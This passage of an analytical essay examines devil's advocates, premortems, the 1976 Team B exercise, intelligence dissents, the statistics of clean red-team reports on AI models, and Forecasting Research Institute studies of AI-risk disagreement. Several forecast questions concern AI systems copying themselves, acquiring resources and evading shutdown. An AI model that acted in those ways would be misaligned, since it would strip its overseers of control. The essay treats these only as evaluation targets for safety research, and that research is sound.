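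Appointing a critic or a rival team can uncover errors, but the critic can also be wrong. Critics who sincerely disagree seem to work better than those playing a role, and a rival team chosen for its opinions may replace one mistake with another.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of early research on devil's advocates found that people who heard one made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report the same advantage for groups, both with a devil's advocate and with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to propose an alternative as well as attack the plan. They compared these groups with groups that relied on expert advice without built-in conflict. These studies therefore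 show that an assigned critic is better than none, in line with the favourable verdict in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*.

Sincere critics seem to do even better than appointed ones. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know either way. Measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with, the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one known to agree with the argument.

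Nemeth says in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that the sincere and assigned critics made identical arguments. If so, the difference came from how listeners responded to the critics. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth's group, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. Artner and colleagues also cite studies in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in the explanation they already preferred. Nemeth suggested in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. A developer that appoints a critic shortly before releasing a model could therefore become more confident in its safety case without having improved it.

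A manager can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can look for people who already do. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had favoured different options before the discussion. But in their own review of many studies, teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. That may be partly because teams argue more when things are going badly.

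These experiments assessed people's ideas and decisions but did not count the factual errors a critic catches. To find an error like the survey miscount that METR noticed, a critic needs access to the data more than a contrary opinion.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Everyone criticises the plan at once, so nobody has to object alone. The technique is popular, but Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the academic literature on it as thin. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised premortems in a 2007 article that cites a single study, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

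In one study, people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might happen. Advocates of premortems sometimes describe this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but the researchers counted the reasons without establishing whether they were correct. The extra reasons help only if at least one is a real weakness that the team had missed.

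Premortems may also lead people to overlook their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that they reduced overconfidence but led people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. A team holding a premortem on a safety evaluation might similarly list ingenious attackers and forget that its own elicitation could have been poor. Asking each member to name one mistake of their own might help, though none of these studies tried it.

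### Team A and Team B

The best-known rival team assessed Soviet nuclear forces in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, thought the official National Intelligence Estimates were too complacent. Earlier estimates had been too low. In 1966 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, and it had about 1,600.

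The board proposed that outsiders examine the same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor George Bush agreed. The CIA's usual team became Team A. There were three B teams, on missile accuracy, air defences and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" normally refers to the third, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led.

Accounts differ on who chose the members. A subcommittee of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that members of the advisory board took an active part in the selection. Pipes maintained in *Team B* (1986) that the CIA recruited them. By his account, he picked two people from the CIA's list and proposed others, of whom the CIA accepted seven and rejected two.

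Team B acknowledged in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had "deliberately selected" analysts known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The team's task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied. When Pipes asked whether he should act as a judge or an advocate, officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make the strongest case he could.

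Team B had access to the raw intelligence that Team A used, although its members had to read some of the most sensitive material at CIA headquarters. They had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

Team B mainly criticized the official analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that foreign leaders think as one's own leaders would in their place. Because Americans valued nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B also objected that the estimates considered each weapon separately and so missed the overall build-up. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West's vital interests directly.

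In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff compared Team B's claims with later evidence and judged that virtually all the team's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile missile | Programme would continue "apace" | None deployed |
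| Detecting submarines without sound | Some systems might already be in use | The threat did not arise |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was unlikely to limit Soviet strategic forces | Leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Garthoff's overall verdict needs some caution, because he had argued against alarming readings of Soviet intentions since the 1970s and the CIA had an interest in the outcome. But Soviet records support him on missile accuracy, which analysts measure by the radius of the circle in which half of a missile's warheads would land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the official estimate for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads was about 470 metres before Team B and generally about 400 metres after 1976. A Soviet official's papers give 650 to 700 metres,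 so the estimate had become less accurate.

The Americans also overestimated the accuracy of the next generation of upgraded Soviet missiles. They feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most American missiles in their silos. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union was barely capable of such an attack in 1991, a decade later than US intelligence had reported. It is unclear how much Team B contributed to this error, because Garthoff attributes the later estimates to Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than expected.

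The submarine case shows a mistake in reasoning as well as a bad forecast. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in ways to find American submarines without using sound, but US intelligence had not seen any finished system. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that some systems might already be in operation. But if a search could have found such a system, failing to find one makes its existence less likely, though only slightly if the search was poor. Team B had a better argument when it objected that the official estimate treated the chance of Soviet success as zero.

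### Choosing people for their views

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report criticised Team B's composition for making the outcome "predetermined". A team whose conclusion is nearly predetermined might warn of a danger 95% of the time if the danger was real, and 90% of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, its warning would raise the probability of danger from 50% to only 51%. Readers would learn almost nothing from the team's conclusion, but they could still learn something by checking its arguments one at a time.

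The advisory board had also chosen people to correct underestimates, an error that may already have reversed. The best-known underestimates dated from the 1960s. A 1989 CIA review, cited by Garthoff, found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. A team chosen in 1976 to push the estimates upward was therefore likely to make forecasts of modernisation worse, just as training against overconfidence can worsen the judgments of analysts who are already underconfident.

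Team B's defenders had serious arguments. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Senator Malcolm Wallop wanted more competing teams, each making the best case it could. He also complained that the Senate report assessed the quality of two estimates without addressing which was right.

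A 2025 introduction in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* defends Team B's diagnosis, arguing that some of the habits the team criticised still distort American assessments. That could be true even though Team B's forecasts failed, because a critic can correctly identify a bad assumption and then replace it with a worse one.

Moynihan's argument justifies inviting one-sided critics, as a court hears a prosecutor, but a court also hears a defence of similar quality and has a judge. In 1976 the CIA sent relatively junior analysts to debate prominent opponents, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right. Leaks to the press during the exercise made a calm comparison even harder. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

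According to the Senate report, the teams on missile accuracy and air defences worked better, and the two sides had a constructive discussion. Their questions were narrower and more technical. But the official estimate of missile accuracy got worse afterwards. The decisive evidence was in Soviet files, and even a constructive discussion can end further from the truth when neither side has the decisive evidence.

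### Printing a dissent

The agencies already had a simpler way to express disagreement. Any agency that took part in an estimate could have its objections printed there, and the estimate of December 1976 contained opposing ones. The military services thought Soviet leaders considered a war-winning capability attainable, while the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Soviet leaders saw it as a practical objective. Later evidence favours the State Department, but a reader in 1976 had several incompatible judgments and no good way to choose between them.

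A printed dissent can at least stop a manager from removing an unwelcome judgment. A paragraph in one draft estimate stated that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to gain the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. An aide to the defence secretary objected to it in 1969. Garthoff writes that the CIA's director deleted the paragraph and the State Department's bureau put it back as its own dissent.

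The same State Department bureau dissented in October 2002 from the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the bureau considered the evidence inadequate. Much of the argument was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The bureau's analysts, like the centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy, thought they were probably for artillery rockets.

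The estimate included this disagreement in its opening judgments, where officials who read the classified version could see it. The bureau also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this objection was easier to miss. CIA director George Tenet explained in July 2003 that it appeared much later in the document, in a passage on a different matter.

The public version left out more of the disagreement. It said that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, and that "some" believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. It didn't name the agencies that disagreed or explain that one of them doubted the overall evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Congress authorised the use of force that month, and the United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq afterwards, reported in 2004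 that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that there was no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

Nobody can know whether a more prominent dissent would have changed the vote, since many politicians had other reasons for supporting the war. But the dissent did not force the agencies to resolve their disagreement. The estimate recorded the competing views of what the tubes were for and left readers to choose between them. This was a technical question, and more work by independent centrifuge and rocket engineers might have settled it before the war.

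A recorded dissent can expose only the errors that somebody has noticed, and a dissenter who is right about one thing can still be wrong about others. The State Department's bureau did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the searchers found no stockpiles of either.

An AI developer could avoid some of these failures by printing each dissent next to the claim it disputes, keeping it in the public summary, and protecting the person who wrote it, as the US nuclear regulator tries to do for its staff. It could also ask both sides to agree on a test that would change one side's mind, and assign someone to run it by a deadline.

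### What a red team's result proves

A red team's motives matter less in judging its finding, because someone else can repeat the attack. But one successful attack does not show how often real attackers would succeed or how much harm they could do. An expert also has to check the model's answer, which might look dangerous but be useless in practice.

A clean report, in which the red team finds nothing, is much harder to interpret. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and a red team finds the flaw in 60% of the flawed models and never reports a flaw that isn't there. It will catch 30 of the flawed models and give clean reports to the other 20, along with the 50 sound ones. A model with a clean report therefore still has a 20 in 70 chance of being flawed, or about 29%.

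In general, if *p* is the probability of a flaw beforehand and *m* is the chance that the team misses an existing flaw, the probability after a clean report is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

A second red team might help a lot or not at all. If its chance of missing a flaw doesn't depend on whether the first team missed it, it will find 12 of the remaining 20 flaws. A model with two clean reports then has an 8 in 58 chance of being flawed, or about 14%. But if the second team has the same blind spots as the first, it will miss all 20, and the chance will stay at 29%. The table also shows a case in between, where the second team finds one in five of the flaws the first team missed.

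| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After one clean report | After two, independent teams | After two, partly shared blind spots | After two, identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% | 24% | 29% |
| 80% | 62% | 39% | 56% | 62% |

Two teams can miss the same flaws even if they never communicate. They may use the same list of known attacks, or the developer may give both the same tools and time limit. Some flaws are also harder to find than others, and the ones the first team missed will tend to be the hard ones. Partial overlap is therefore often a more realistic assumption than full independence. A developer can reduce the overlap by hiring people with different skills and letting them choose their own methods.

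The starting probability matters as much as the second team. Two people who agree about everything the red team did can still draw different conclusions from a clean report. If one began at 20% and the other at 80%, they would be at 9% and 62% after the report.

A team's skill, effort and access determine how much its clean report should count. A team with only two days and limited access might find a real flaw just 20% of the time, so its clean report would lower a 50% chance of a flaw only to 44%. Lowering that chance to about 1% would take about five clean reports from independent teams that each find 60% of flaws, or about twenty if each finds 20%.

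Nobody knows a red team's success rate in advance. A developer could estimate it by planting flaws in a copy of the model without telling the team what or where they are. If the team found six out of ten, the best estimate would be 60%, but the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 88%. If a model had a 50% chance of a flaw before the team examined it, a clean report would lower that chance to between about 11% and 43%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimated success rate too high.

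When two teams do find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. There are then probably about 20 in total, and since the teams have found 16 different ones, about 4 remain. But this estimate also assumes that the teams find flaws independently. If they had used similar methods and found 9 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be about 13, all of which they had already found, even if there were many others that neither team knew how to look for.

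## Can forecasters who disagree about AI risk persuade each other?

Rival teams and red teams look for faults in somebody else's work. Another approach is to pay people who sincerely disagree to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried this twice with the long-run risks of AI. The participants came to understand each other fairly well but hardly changed their estimates. The second attempt did clarify what they disagreed about, and it produced a way to score how much each piece of future evidence would matter to them.

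### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The rest were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours' work a week. In it, the organizers asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, says there were also prizes for good written arguments.

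The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the forecasters who were right, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The hope is that the easiest way to predict a group of accurate people is to work out the right answer, but the method also rewards knowing the group's opinions. People with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters scored better than experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

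The two groups finished far apart on AI risk. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation, but estimates that are too low can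 also go uncorrected without feedback, so it doesn't show which group was wrong.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Some critics of the tournament thought that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. Others thought that nobody had presented the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023, the institute tested these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, which is a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what would change their minds. The full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A version came out in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

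The study had 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

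The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would move the two sides' estimates closer together. The researchers also used the word for questions whose answers would change one side's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

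Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But the sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

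Discussion explains only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers were responding. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI risk.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other group had said. The concerned participants knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. But at least one argument was missing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

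### How to score a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four into questions to forecast in about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how likely a participant thought a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the participant's current estimate of catastrophe.

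Suppose Ana is worried about AI and Ben is not. A possible crux is whether an evaluator will show by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 32% | 5.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 12% | 0.5% |
| Current estimate of the risk | 20% | 1% |

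Ana has a 40% chance of raising her estimate by 12 percentage points and a 60% chance of lowering it by 8. The expected size of the change is therefore 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6 points. For Ben it is only 0.9 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this score, which they call the value of information, because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the current estimate, *c* the chance of the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates with and without it, the score is

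*H*(*p*) − *c* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *c*) *H*(*p*₀), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*).

*H* measures uncertainty, so the score is the amount of uncertainty that the answer should remove. Dividing it by *H*(*p*) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty removed, which would be 100% for an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The answer to Ana's question should remove about 6% of her uncertainty and about 11% of Ben's. Ben's share is larger, even though he would move by fewer percentage points, because he had much less uncertainty to begin with.

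A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the gap between two people should narrow. Ana and Ben are now 19 points apart. They would be 26.5 points apart if the finding happened and 11.5 if it didn't. To average these, the researchers need one probability for the finding, and they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ana's odds are 2 to 3 and Ben's are 1 to 9, which gives a combined probability of about 21%. The expected gap is then 0.21 × 26.5 + 0.79 × 11.5, or about 14.7 points, which is 23% narrower than before. (The study puts this score on a logarithmic scale too.)

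Each of them expects the other's estimate to move toward their own. By Ana's probabilities, her estimate will stay at 20% on average, while Ben's will rise from 1% to 2.5%. By Ben's probabilities, his estimate will stay at 1% on average, while Ana's will fall from 20% to 14%. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap would stay at exactly 19 points, provided Ana remained the more worried of the two whatever happened. A crux can therefore narrow a gap like this one on average only if the two people disagree about how likely it is.

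### What would change their minds

The table gives median answers for five of the real questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not add up as one person's answers would.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
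| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

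The METR question was expected to narrow disagreement more than any other, but only slightly. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and one of two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. In the pair with the median score, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. The answer should narrow that gap by only about one percentage point, or 5% of it.

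Most of that narrowing would come from a negative answer, which would reassure the concerned participant. A positive answer would widen this pair's gap to about 30 points. Some concerned participants thought a positive answer would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would find it reassuring that the evaluation had worked.

Both groups would learn most from people like themselves. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would. The answer to the second question would probably push the groups further apart, because it would not affect the median sceptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly expected trusted peers who changed their minds to have learned something important, rather than wanting to conform. But these questions don't help anyone choose an experiment,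 because somebody else would still have to find the evidence.

Neither economic growth nor a US law requiring tests of AI systems before deployment would change the median estimate in either group, though both are popular topics.

The sceptics' low initial estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or above, because a higher chance would by itself imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

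### Where the disagreement comes from

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The groups also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad in that time, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

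The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed more about timing. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The tournament results show a similar pattern. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but 8 times for 2100, although the difference in percentage points was larger for 2100.

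The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain hard and that society would respond well to warnings. But the two sides disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

The two groups based these forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated.

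Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, so the concerned group might make long arguments because its position requires them, not because it prefers them. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. This reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not strong enough. That is a reasonable point, though superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions about the next year or two.

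Koçak and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from podcast interviews rather than months of meetings. If both studies are right, having each side read the other's sources will not resolve the disagreement.

### How much 22 people can show

With eleven people in each group, one or two unusual answers can shift a median, and the researchers could not reliably rank most of the cruxes. Many scores also rest on ten-minute guesses. Participants may not change their minds as they predicted, and nobody will be able to check most of the questions until 2030.

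The selection of participants matters even more. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed with each other. The sceptics had already heard many arguments about AI risk in an earlier tournament and still put the probability of extinction below 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than people new to the subject. The concerned participants were largely recommended by the funder or drawn from the research community around it. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who are undecided, or about two evaluators who disagree over a test they could run again.

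Adversarial collaboration seems to go better in ordinary science. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had tried it, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some said, for example, that they now knew when each side's theory held. These scientists could collect new data together, but forecasters can't run experiments to settle questions about the year 2100.

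### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
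|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives about 65 to 1, but the results are far from independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores. The right figure for all four is probably closer to the range for a single result than to 65 to 1.

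The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen, which they expected to fall more than it did. They may simply have expected faster change in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

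Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

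### The biological-risk survey

In 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic in 330 years. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one in 67 years.

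AI reached that score years earlier than the experts expected. *AI and biological risk*, a review of such tests, reports that AI systems also outperformed 94% of individual expert virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities.

The experts' own conditional forecasts implied that they should raise their estimate fivefold when they learned the result. They might reasonably have raised it less, because a test that AI passed so early may be a poorer guide to real danger than they had assumed, and the uplift trials showed that people with a capable model can still struggle in the laboratory. The institute would have to ask them again to learn their new estimate. But this part of the error concerned a measurable fact, and organisers can reduce such errors by giving forecasters the latest test results before asking for probabilities.

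The institute later tried something closer to a quick crux. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial with novices. They also stated in advance how different outcomes would change their estimates of biological risk. Stating this in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and the trial's result comes within months.

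### A panel that returns to its questions

The institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's abilities and effects. The second round, *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists and people working in the industry. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

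In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the first round to repeat a question from the panel's first survey in 2025. Repeating a question lets researchers see whether experts' and superforecasters' forecasts move closer together as evidence comes in.

Even reporting such forecasts can cause a dispute. The institute's fifth round, published in February 2026, covered when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its complaint by comparing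 the post with the report.

### What a good record says about 2100

A forecaster who predicted recent AI progress well has earned some trust about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Whether such AI would cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and benchmark scores provide much less evidence about it.

A survey after the 2022 tournament suggests that most of the gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk would remain even if they agreed that powerful AI was coming. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world just as deeply. Hadshar reports that this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Only about 20 experts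 answered, so these ratios are imprecise.

The more accurate forecasters also did not lean towards either side. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. Most of those questions were not about AI, so a longer record on AI alone might reveal a connection.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1 on the arrival of such AI, but it would be much weaker evidence that their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction was better than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

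## How should conflicting probabilities be combined?

The forecasters in the persuasion studies talked for months and still disagreed widely. Despite such disagreement, someone deciding whether a safeguard is worth adopting, for example, may need a single probability. Aggregation produces one by combining several people's estimates with a fixed rule. The choice of rule matters most when the estimates are small and far apart, as estimates of AI catastrophe often are.

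### Four rules

Suppose *n* assessors give an event the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The most common rules are:

- The arithmetic mean, (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- The median, which is the middle estimate, or the mean of the middle two if *n* is even.
- The geometric mean of odds. Each probability becomes odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). The combined odds *O* are the *n*th root of *o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ, and the combined probability is *O* / (1 + *O*).
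- The performance-weighted mean, *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1 and assessors with better records get larger ones.

If one assessor puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 999 and 1 to 4, is 1 to √(999 × 4), or about 1 to 63, which is a probability of 1.6%. If the first assessor gets three quarters of the weight because of a better record, the weighted arithmetic mean is about 5%. The table also shows the results when a third assessor estimates 1%.

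| Rule | 0.1% and 20% | 0.1%, 1% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 7% |
| Median | 10% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent the disaster, which would do $500 million of damage. On expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 2%. Given the same assessments, a company that uses the arithmetic mean will buy it, and a company that uses the geometric mean of odds will not.

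The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the assessors is right but can't tell which. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, explain this with two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. A marble drawn from an urn picked at random has a 60% chance of being red. If the higher figure is twice as credible as the lower, the weighted mean is 67%. But the unweighted mean of two estimates is always at least half the higher one, so an assessor who exaggerates a danger has a lot of influence.

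The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both assessors are probably wrong by similar factors in opposite directions. In the example, that would mean one assessor's odds are about 16 times too low and the other's about 16 times too high. Estimates near zero influence the result most. If the first assessor said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. An estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the other assessor said.

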